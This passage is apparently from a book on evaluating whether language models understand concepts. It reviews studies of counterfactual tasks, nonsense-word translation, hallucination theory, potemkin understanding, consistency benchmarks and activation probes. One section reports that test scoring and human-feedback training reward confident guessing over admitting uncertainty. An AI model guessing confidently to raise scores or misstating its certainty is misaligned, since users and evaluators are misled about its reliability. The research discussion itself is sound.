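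Newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, approach the altered sums differently. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses Wu and colleagues' addition prompt and prints some of the responses. For 66 + 50 in base 7, the model adds the columns, carrying at seven, and gets 146. It also converts both numbers to base 10, adds 48 and 35, and checks that 146 in base 7 is 83. Its use of two methods is hard to explain by a memorised sum, but it could be following a well-learned recipe for converting bases, which many textbooks contain.

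Open-ended changes remain harder. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked models to trace the long-term consequences of imaginary changes to the world, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62. The scoring considers both how many consequences an answer covers and whether they are coherent, so a model can lose points for leaving something out.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, the 2026 study of rules for invented languages, includes a control that other tests could copy. Mentioning an odd feature in a prompt can make it more likely to appear in the answer, so the study compared prompts that only mentioned a feature with prompts that told the model to use it. Neither kind of prompt gave examples of correct output. The models responded differently to the two, which they would not have done if the feature had appeared in their answers only because the prompt mentioned it.

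### Common and uncommon answers

Surface statistics can influence a model's answer even when the rules of the task stay the same. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that people should expect this from systems trained to predict the next word. One of their tasks was rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that "box" becomes "obk". The procedure is the same for every message, so if a model decodes common sentences more accurately than strange ones, something other than the procedure is affecting the result.

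McCoy and colleagues found such effects and then looked for them in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 did much better than its predecessors on many of the tasks but was still sensitive to how probable the text was. In 2025, Michaelov and colleagues found a related bias in their models, which gave common words more probability than the four preceding words justified.

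A frequency effect shows that statistics contribute to an answer, but it does not show that they produce all of it. Suppose a model decodes a cipher properly but imperfectly and can't tell whether a word is "box" or "bow". If the sentence is about Anna's key, it makes sense to choose "box". In probability terms:

P(message | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right comes from the decoding and the second from how common the message is. A system that uses both factors and a system that mostly guesses will both make more mistakes on unusual messages. A tester can tell them apart by using messages of random letters, where the second factor doesn't help. McCoy and colleagues themselves thought it remarkable that a next-word predictor could do rot-13 at all.

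### Testing people and models under the same conditions

Comparisons between people and models often go wrong because the two are tested under different conditions. A person adding in base 9 for the first time may be slow and want a pencil. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse at their altered tasks under time pressure but would manage with enough time. Linguists describe this as the difference between competence and performance. It would be unfair to compare a person who has enough time with a model that has to answer at once.

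The effect can be large. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) asked six models to count letters. They were right 80.3 per cent of the time with reasoning turned off and 99.3 per cent with it set to high. Someone who had run only the first condition might have concluded that the models couldn't count letters. The test had 3,000 answers per condition but only five different questions, so it is better evidence about the effect of the setting than about letter-counting in general.

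The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A model with a 10 per cent chance per attempt will succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 97 per cent of the time. Comparing this with the score of people who each had one try would be misleading, but repeated attempts can show how a model's chance of success varies between problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models pairs of mathematics problems. On average, the models solved both problems in 8.2 per cent of first attempts. Given many attempts, in most cases 128, they solved 33.3 per cent of the pairs at least once. If they had had an 8.2 per cent chance on every pair, they would have solved nearly all of them within 128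 attempts. The test therefore probably included some pairs that the models could sometimes solve and many that they could hardly ever solve.

### Replacing familiar words with nonsense

All of these tests use ordinary words, so models can still draw on which words usually appear together. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in English passages with random made-up words, and asked models to translate the result back. They kept the word order, small words like "the" and "in", and endings like "-ed". "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". The altered sentence could mean almost anything by itself, but when it appeared in a longer passage altered the same way, models translated it as "He dragged a spare chair".

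To rule out memorization, they included some texts that were only hours or days old. One was an ESPN report about an American football player, used the day it appeared. They changed his 88 receptions for 884 yards to "88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the receptions, the yards and a one-year deal worth $12 million, but it named the wrong teams and turned years of "relative mediocrity" into years of "steady growth".

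Another text was a Reddit question about whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the nonsense version as a question about whether the flavouring MSG was safe. When the researchers restored "Netherlands" in place of one nonsense word, o3 wrote about smoked beef in a Dutch supermarket and recovered the rest of the story almost intact. Restoring that word changed how o3 translated sentences that didn't contain it.

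These results exclude any rule that depends on which words usually occur near "plonges", since the word had no earlier uses. But the test leaves much of the surrounding English intact. A number, a gap, "for", a larger number and another gap may be enough to suggest receptions and yards, and some of Nguyen's n-gram rules have such gaps. Explaining why a nonsense word keeps the same meaning throughout a passage, or why "Netherlands" affects the meat, is harder with such rules. Someone defending the statistical hypothesis would need rules that connect distant sentences and adjust to one another.

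Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas would deny that we have to choose. They call what the models do pattern matching, and they think human thought is mostly pattern matching too. Their notion of a "pattern" is much broader than surface statistics and includes things as abstract as the structure of a shopping trip. A model could match such patterns by representing who bought what.

Another of their passages shows why tests need fresh texts. It came from the supplement to a published paper and explained that American federal law overrides state law, using a Massachusetts law about hearing-aid labels as an example. The researchers replaced every content word with "BLANK", and Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the legal principle. It wrote about cigarette packets instead of hearing aids, which suggests that it wasn't reciting the original. But it also named Massachusetts, although nothing in the masked text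 indicated the state. The passage, or an account of a similar dispute there, may have been in its training data.

The evidence so far consists mostly of examples. The researchers also translated 150 passages of fiction, podcasts and scripts and used a program to score how similar each translation was to the original. They call this score a rough measure, and as of January 2026 they had not published the full results. The scores need a baseline, because two unrelated football reports will also be quite similar. One could check whether each translation is closer to its own original than to other texts of the same type.

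A fuller design would also vary the words and the sentence structure separately. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) creates four versions of each sentence for a different purpose, comparing the internal states of models. Applied to the sentence about the chair, the scheme gives:

| Version | Familiar words | Sentence structure | Example |
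|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | He dragged a second chair |
| Nonsense sentence | No | Yes | He dwushed a ghanc zawk |
| Word list | Yes | No | chair second dragged |
| Nonsense list | No | No | zawk ghanc dwushed |

If a model could tell what a passage was about from the word list but not from the nonsense sentences, it would be relying mainly on vocabulary. Any success with the nonsense lists would mean that the test contained some other, unintended clue, perhaps a made-up word that looked like a real one.

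A model can still pass a test written in nonsense words by following a rule about word position. Given "Anna moved the zawk from the phrue to the kirf", it can find the zawk by repeating the last noun. The tester therefore needs to add a sentence such as "The thrinch is empty", so that the last noun is the wrong answer.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Memorization is easiest to rule out when a problem has not been solved before. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can lead to infinite speeds if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced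 with a great deal of help from AI, that this can happen without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed their proof in a post that month. A computer can check versions of both proofs line by line.

Because no proof had appeared in print, the models could not have recited one. The computer check also rules out lucky guesses at a final answer and arguments that merely sound like mathematics, since every step has to follow from earlier ones. However, the check depends on people having stated the theorem correctly in the formal language.

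A model may have seen work that was never published. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Whoever is right, the models had certainly learned from a large published literature on fluid equations. The proofs rule out recall of the whole answer, but many of the techniques in them may have appeared in the training data.

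They also don't show how much of the credit belongs to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the term "harness" for the software that surrounds a model, writes its prompts, runs its tools and stores its results. A harness can let thousands of agents try different ideas and use a proof checker to throw out the failures. If one in a thousand attempts at an intermediate step succeeds, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a success, and readers of the finished proof will see only a successful attempt.

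However, search alone can't have found the proofs. With 100 possible moves at each of 40 steps, there are 10^80 sequences to try. A checker can test only whether a move is valid, not whether it is useful, so something else has to pick out the promising moves. The model might do this with internal representations of the mathematical objects or with a very detailed sense of how such proofs usually continue, and a correct proof looks the same in either case.

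Researchers could at least measure how much the model contributes. They could swap in a weaker model, or even an n-gram predictor trained on mathematical papers, while keeping the harness, the checker and the number of attempts fixed. They could then give the original model the same problems with no tools and a single attempt. For proofs written with people, they would also need a record of who suggested which idea.

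## What confident errors, contradictions and hallucinations show

Sceptics often argue from a model's mistakes. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, and it did so clearly and correctly. When they asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when they asked about those words, it seemed to recognise that they didn't. A person who could give that explanation would be unlikely to make that mistake and then point it out. Sceptics conclude that the model has no concept of rhyme and was only repeating a familiar definition.

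This argument assumes that a system with the concept wouldn't contradict itself. But people make mistakes with concepts they have, and psychologists have had to work out when a failure shows that somebody lacks an ability.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, what a speaker knows about her language, and performance, how she uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. The psychologist Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. An English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" although she knows the past tense of "swim". Most people also stumble over sentences with several nested clauses, such as "The key that the girl who the dog bit dropped was red". They know the grammar, but they run out of working memory. But an English speaker who can't follow a sentence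 in Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

Psychologists tell such cases apart by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the failure goes away. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies puppet shows where some objects seemed to float, the babies stared longer at the floating ones. Other researchers suspected that chimpanzees fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so they taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language.

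Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define a model's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This lets them avoid the question of whether a model can know anything. They describe several obstacles that can hide this capacity, such as a question that demands an extra skill. In one study, researchers asked models which was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also measured the probability the models assigned to each sentence, which often revealed more sensitivity to grammar than the answers did.

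A model may also make an error because it does too little computation. One experimental model, which refines its internal state in repeated steps, was given a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. It preferred "jars" after a few steps, but the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. In other networks, one process interferes with another. A small network trained on a type of addition may already contain a general method, while answers it memorised earlier still spoil its results on new sums.

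As with the miscounted r's in "strawberry", this excuse is legitimate only if removing the obstacle removes the error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. V3's mistake is therefore poor evidence that models of this type lack any concept of counting.

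Some disputes of this kind are harder to settle. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match people at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the new puzzles require counting along the shuffled alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible. If it is right, a model with a reliable way to count should do about as well with the shuffled alphabet as with the ordinary one. If the model still did much worse, poor counting would not explain the difference.

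Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence almost entirely in one direction. Researchers readily point out that a model may succeed without competence, like a student who cheats, but they seldom consider that it may fail despite having competence, like a student who panics. People who believe that models have concepts often make the opposite mistake, explaining away failures while accepting successes too easily.

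### How much an error weighs

One way to treat both sides alike is to ask how much more probable the error is if the model lacks the concept than if it has it:

likelihood ratio = P(error | no concept) / P(error | concept)

Multiplying the odds against the concept by this ratio gives the odds after the error.

Suppose a model answers the usual story about Anna's key correctly but names the wrong box when the familiar wording changes. A model that relied on the wording might make this mistake 60 per cent of the time, and one with a record of the key's location 10 per cent. Now suppose we are testing whether a model has the concept of a birthday, and it gives the wrong date for an obscure person. A model without the concept might be wrong 90 per cent of the time, but one with it might still be wrong 80 per cent of the time, because knowing what a birthday is doesn't tell you when a stranger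 was born. The percentages in both examples are made up.

| Error | Probability without the concept | Probability with the concept | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the concept afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box, but only when the familiar wording changes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 14% |
| Wrong birthday for an obscure person | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 47% |

Wrong birthdays wouldn't be independent evidence, since the same gap in the training text could explain many of them. Even if they were, it would take about fifteen to provide as much evidence as one error of the other type.

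The same numbers determine what a success is worth. A right answer to the reworded story has a probability of 0.9 with the record and 0.4 without it, so it would raise the probability of the record from 50 to 69 per cent. Before the test, there is a 35 per cent chance of an error, which would lower the figure to 14 per cent, and a 65 per cent chance of a right answer, which would raise it to 69. These average out at the original 50:

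0.35 × 14% + 0.65 × 69% ≈ 50%

If a success on any test would make someone more confident that a model understands, a failure must make them less confident, and by more if failure was the less likely result. A sceptic who dismisses every success as imitation can't count failures on the same test as evidence against understanding.

A tester can estimate how likely an error would be if the model lacked the concept by running simple rules about words on the same questions. It is harder to estimate how likely the error would be if the model had the concept, but results from people or from models built to have it would help. Results also tend to be mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly in 51 per cent of cases when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Word statistics therefore contributed, but guessing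 likely sentences would almost never produce the unlikely answers.

### Guesses about facts that appear once

Hallucinations are plausible false statements that a model makes confidently. In a study of them, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They explain such answers by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and recognising them. Take a set of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half errors chosen at random. One can use a language model to sort them by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, namely 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

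error rate of the model's own statements ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

If the model accepts an error, it must give that error a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes produce it. Rejecting a valid statement means giving it too little probability. Since probabilities add up to 1, the missing probability goes to other statements, and most of it goes to errors because they greatly outnumber the valid statements. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid statements each make up half of the set.

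The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain. δ is the difference between how often statements from the training text pass the threshold and how often the model's own statements do. It should be small after the initial training on text, because otherwise scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down could reduce the model's loss.

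Birthdays are hard to sort because they follow no pattern. For each person there are 364 wrong dates, and a model that hasn't learned the right one can't work it out. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the singleton rate s, the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by the number of training examples, N. They adapt an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the birthday notices you have read concern people who came up only once, then roughly a fifth of the notices you read next will concern people who haven't come up at all. With a probability of at least 99 per cent:

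error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and 100 million examples, the model's error rate will be at least 18 per cent minus δ. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved a similar result that didn't allow for questions or answers like "I don't know".

This derivation applies to any well-calibrated system that learned from such data, whether or not it has concepts, and even if it represents people, births and calendars perfectly. Freedom from hallucination isn't a sign of understanding either. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it uses only a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Its list includes the chemical symbol for gold, but few people would say that this means it understands chemistry.

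A wrong date can still be evidence that a model lacks the concept of a birthday if the date is impossible, such as "30 February" or a date of birth later than the person's death. DeepSeek-V3's three answers were all possible birthdays.

### Why the guesses sound confident

The mathematics explains why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade their models. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model that picks a date at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, more than it would get for "I don't know". Developers who select and train models for high scores therefore encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human feedback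 can reward confident answers whether or not they are right.

Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. When t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing a birthday would lose points on average.

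A model's confident tone is partly a product of training, and it may not match the probability that the model computes for its answer. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. If a model gives a wrong answer confidently, the confident tone therefore adds little evidence that it lacks the relevant concept. The tone is mainly evidence that the model is poor at reporting how sure it is.

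### Signals of what the model knows

Some models contain information about which subjects they lack facts on, even when they answer questions about those subjects anyway. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an item known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Using a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, they found some features that were active almost only on known items and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. One of the features for unknown items was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

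Ferrando and colleagues also strengthened the features to test their effects. When they strengthened the feature for unknown items, the smaller chat model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Without any change, the model said it couldn't answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. When they strengthened the feature for known items, it made up an answer. For comparison, they also strengthened ten randomly chosen features. The effects of the known and unknown features were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

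*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) describes the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the researchers found that Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and that "known entity" circuits can override this, sometimes wrongly. For example, a model might recognise a person's name without having learned anything else about them. If recognising the name switches off the refusal, the model makes up an answer.

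A hallucination that arises in this way is evidence of a faulty signal, but it is little evidence about whether the model has concepts of dates, people or films. The signal is not strong evidence for concepts either. "12 Angry Men" occurs far more often in text than "20 Angry Men", so a feature could separate them by how familiar the words are, which is a surface statistic. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the model's awareness of what it knows may not extend beyond recalling facts to other kinds of self-knowledge.

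Kalai and colleagues cite other evidence that activations carry information about whether an answer is correct. Ferrando and colleagues, too, found features that seem to represent uncertainty and help to predict wrong answers. It is also possible to estimate a model's uncertainty without looking inside it. Researchers at Oxford developed a measure called semantic entropy, for which one asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If a share pᵢ of the answers has meaning i, then:

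semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

"In the blue box" and "it's in the blue one" count as the same answer. If all the answers agree in meaning, the entropy is zero. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays give an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible value for three answers. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing, but low entropy doesn't show that it is right, since a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it every time.

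### Correct definitions and wrong uses

The rhyme example is more of a problem for those who believe models have internal concepts, because the model had just stated the information it needed. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages. People tend to misunderstand a concept in consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and will also give the wrong definition. This consistency means that a few well-chosen questions, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone, can rule out all the ways people misunderstand a concept. If a model can pass the keystone and still get the concept wrong, an exam designed for people won't show whether the model understands.

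They used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example of their own, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. The "potemkin rate" is the share of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly:

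| Task | Potemkin rate, all models | Actual share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The two figures for classification differ because the researchers doubled the error rate, so that a model guessing between yes and no would score 1. A model would score 0.55 if it guessed on 55 per cent of the questions and knew the answers to the rest. That falls far short of mastery, but it is much better than a model with only a façade of understanding would do.

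In a further test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, classified it as one or the other. The average incoherence score was 0.22, meaning the models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.03 and 0.04. But R1 was no better than average at editing examples, with a potemkin rate of 0.52, so a model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong.

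Mancoridis and colleagues consider the objection that one definition isn't enough to show understanding, even in a person. They simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications, but this helped only modestly. They answer the objection that people might also fail the tasks by giving examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Giving the same questions to people who had defined the concepts correctly would have been stronger evidence, because it would have shown how often humans make such mistakes. Some of the questions were also matters of judgement, such as whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias.

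Mancoridis and colleagues also sometimes infer misunderstanding from error too quickly. In a third test, Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then disagreed with its own answer when asked to check it. They count every such disagreement as a misunderstanding and call the resulting rate a lower bound. This doesn't allow for slips in performance, since someone who knows what a cousin is can still lose count of the generations.

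Still, the results weaken the common argument that a model has a concept because it can define it. Definitions of "haiku" and "sunk cost fallacy" appear in many texts, so a model is likely to produce a good one whether or not it has the concept. A correct definition from a model therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it very weak evidence, although the same definition from a student would be quite good evidence. The wrong uses are evidence against a single representation of rhyme that the model uses both to explain rhyme and to write it. They are compatible with separate states for the two tasks, one of which works better than the other.

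### The reversal curse

A similar split used to appear in models' knowledge of facts. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which models that had learned "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A". *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of models that could name a celebrity's parent but couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent's name.

Models reversed the relevant facts without difficulty when those facts were in the prompt, so their failure to reverse facts learned in training doesn't show that they had no concept of a parent and had only learned which name follows which. The textbook concludes that the models could grasp that the relation works both ways, and that the problem lay in how training stores facts. This is plausible, because if the text says "Anna's mother is Marta", training makes "Marta" more probable after "Anna's mother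 is" but does nothing directly to make "Anna" more probable after a mention of Marta. People have one-way memories too, and most find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards.

The reversal curse was good evidence that these models did not store such facts in a form they could use in both directions. But we can't infer much from it about whether they had the concept of a parent, because the error went away when the prompt supplied both facts.

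### Consistency in current models

Most of these findings concern models that are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measured how consistently 18 recent models answer simple questions. Each of the test's 136 groups contains an original question and three close variants with different names, layouts or details. Models must, for example, count objects in a picture or follow an object through a series of moves.

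On a single try, the five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right. Kelly and colleagues then collected six answers to each question. For each group of four questions, they calculated the chance that if they picked four of the six answers to each question at random, all sixteen would be correct. The five models averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent. The measure is so strict that if a model gets three questions in a group right every time and the fourth right five times out of six, its consistency score is only 33 per cent, although its single-try score for the group is 96 per cent.

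The pattern of failures is more informative than the totals. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random and equally likely on any attempt, it would have scored about 70 per cent for consistency. It scored higher because it tended to fail the same few questions repeatedly. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants. Among the twelve best models, in most groups where a model failed at all, it failed only one of the four questions and solved the other three on all six attempts.

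A model with no concept of left and right should have trouble with all four versions. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying capability. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that the capability is a concept. A collection of overlapping rules could also cover three versions of a question and miss the fourth. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models did. Something about that version must be difficult for them, but it could as easily be a detail in a picture as a gap in their rules.

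Kelly and colleagues also had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause, so the shares are approximate. About 73 per cent were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting keys that overlap on a ring. These are weak evidence about concepts, since a person with poor eyesight would make them too. In 8 per cent, the tested model answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the standard solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Errors of this kind have a high likelihood ratio. They occurred in less than 1 per cent of all attempts, but the rate on altered riddles must be higher, because only some of the questions gave models a chance to make them.

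Another 132 failures, most of them by the smallest models, were slips in carrying out simple procedures on text. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. These responses contradict themselves, but the working is fairly good evidence that the model had a method that would have given the right answer.

### People contradict themselves too

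Kelly and colleagues gave the original questions to people, who worked without calculators or other tools. On the questions in the final test, people answered correctly 90.8 per cent of the time. That figure is inflated, because the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four people answered correctly. Before that selection, it was 80.3 per cent. The researchers also biased the test against the models by keeping only questions that at least one model got wrong.

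Nobody tested the people for consistency. A person with a 90.8 per cent chance of being right on each of sixteen independent attempts would get all sixteen right only about 21 per cent of the time. Real people would probably do better because they would remember their earlier answers, whereas the models started afresh each time.

Some of the human errors look like those language models make. When the researchers asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. It would be odd to conclude from these errors that the people had no concept of a treaty, or of "if" and "then".

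Buckner points out in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics have examined machines' scores much more carefully than the human scores they compare them with. But the comparison with people is limited, because we have other evidence that the person who named a treaty knows what one is, including everything else she can do with the word. Human errors show that the probability of error is never zero even when someone has the concept, and that for some questions it is quite high.

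### What different wrong answers count against

An error can count against one claim about a model and leave a closely related one untouched. Suppose that Anna moves the key from the red box to the blue one, and that the story then mentions that the green box stayed empty. Different mistakes about the story have different implications:

| What the model does | What this counts against | What it leaves open |
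|---|---|---|
| It says the key is in the green box | Use of any record of the key's location | Whether it keeps a record in stories without a distracting colour |
| It says the key is in the red box | Updating the record when Anna moves the key | Whether it recorded where the key was at first |
| It says the key is in the blue box, and later that the blue box is empty | A single record that supplies both answers | Whether it has separate records for keys and boxes |
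| It is right after five moves but wrong after fifty | The ability to keep a record up to date for that long | Whether it uses a record in short stories |
| It makes up a surname for Anna | A reliable signal of what the story doesn't say | Whether it tracks the key |

The answer "green" is the strongest evidence against the concept hypothesis, because the last-colour rule predicts that mistake. "Red" suggests a different failure, which a tester could investigate by replacing "moved" with "carried" or "put".

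Even so, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had no record of the key or had one and didn't use it. A model that answers "green" might have kept track of the key correctly until the irrelevant sentence made another colour the more likely answer. Its activations might differ between the two cases even though its written answer would be the same.

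## Reading information out of a model's activations

A language model may wrongly say that Anna's key is in the green box even though its activations contain the right location. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small separate model that they train to read one property from the language model's activations. Training the probe does not change the language model.

### How a linear probe works

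Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations just before its answer indicate which of two boxes holds the key. We run the model on a few thousand stories and save a vector of activations, h, from one layer for each story. We label each vector "red" or "blue" according to where the key really is. A linear probe multiplies every number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

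p(blue) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

This example uses three activations, though real vectors contain thousands. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and b = −0.5, activations of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give a total of 1.8 (2.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5), which corresponds to a probability of 86 per cent for "blue". Activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6 give −0.9, or 29 per cent, so the prediction is "red". The method is logistic regression with activations as its input, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

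Researchers also use small neural networks with one or two hidden layers as probes. These can find information that a linear probe would miss, but they can also compute more of it themselves instead of reading it from the model's activations.

### Why an accurate probe can mislead

The simplest danger is that the probe has memorised its training examples. If each vector contains more numbers than there are stories, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on held-out stories, which they did not use to train the probe. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) trained some probes that were right on 80 to 93 per cent of their training puzzles but only 24 to 31 per cent of new ones. Variants of the same story have to go in the same set, either training or held-out, since otherwise the probe may get a held-out story right only because it was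 trained on a near-copy.

A probe can also pass this test by working out the answer from the words. Once training has fixed a model's parameters, the story determines the activations. They therefore can't contain more information about the key than the story does:

I(activations; location) ≤ I(story; location)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A reader can always work out from the story where the key is, so the activations may contain its location merely because they preserve the words. We want to know whether the model has already computed the location or whether the probe computes it from the preserved words.

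One safeguard is to train the same probe on a network with random parameters. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label words in newspaper text by part of speech, with 45 labels in all. A linear probe was right for 97.2 per cent of words using ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent using its second. It was right for 96.3 per cent when they kept ELMo's vectors for single words but used untrained layers to combine them. Most of the accuracy therefore came from information about individual words, which was available without training those layers.

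Another safeguard is a text-only baseline, which predicts the property without using activations. In the key example, the last-colour rule could serve as this baseline. If the rule finds the right box in 90 per cent of the stories, a probe score of 91 per cent is very little evidence that the model tracks where the key is.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's own safeguard measures how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept it wherever the word occurred, so that "key" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Knowledge of English doesn't help with this control task. The probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. They define selectivity as:

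selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned meaningless labels nearly as well as real ones. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. It also tended to label "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe was working out the label itself by combining separate clues, such as the final "s".

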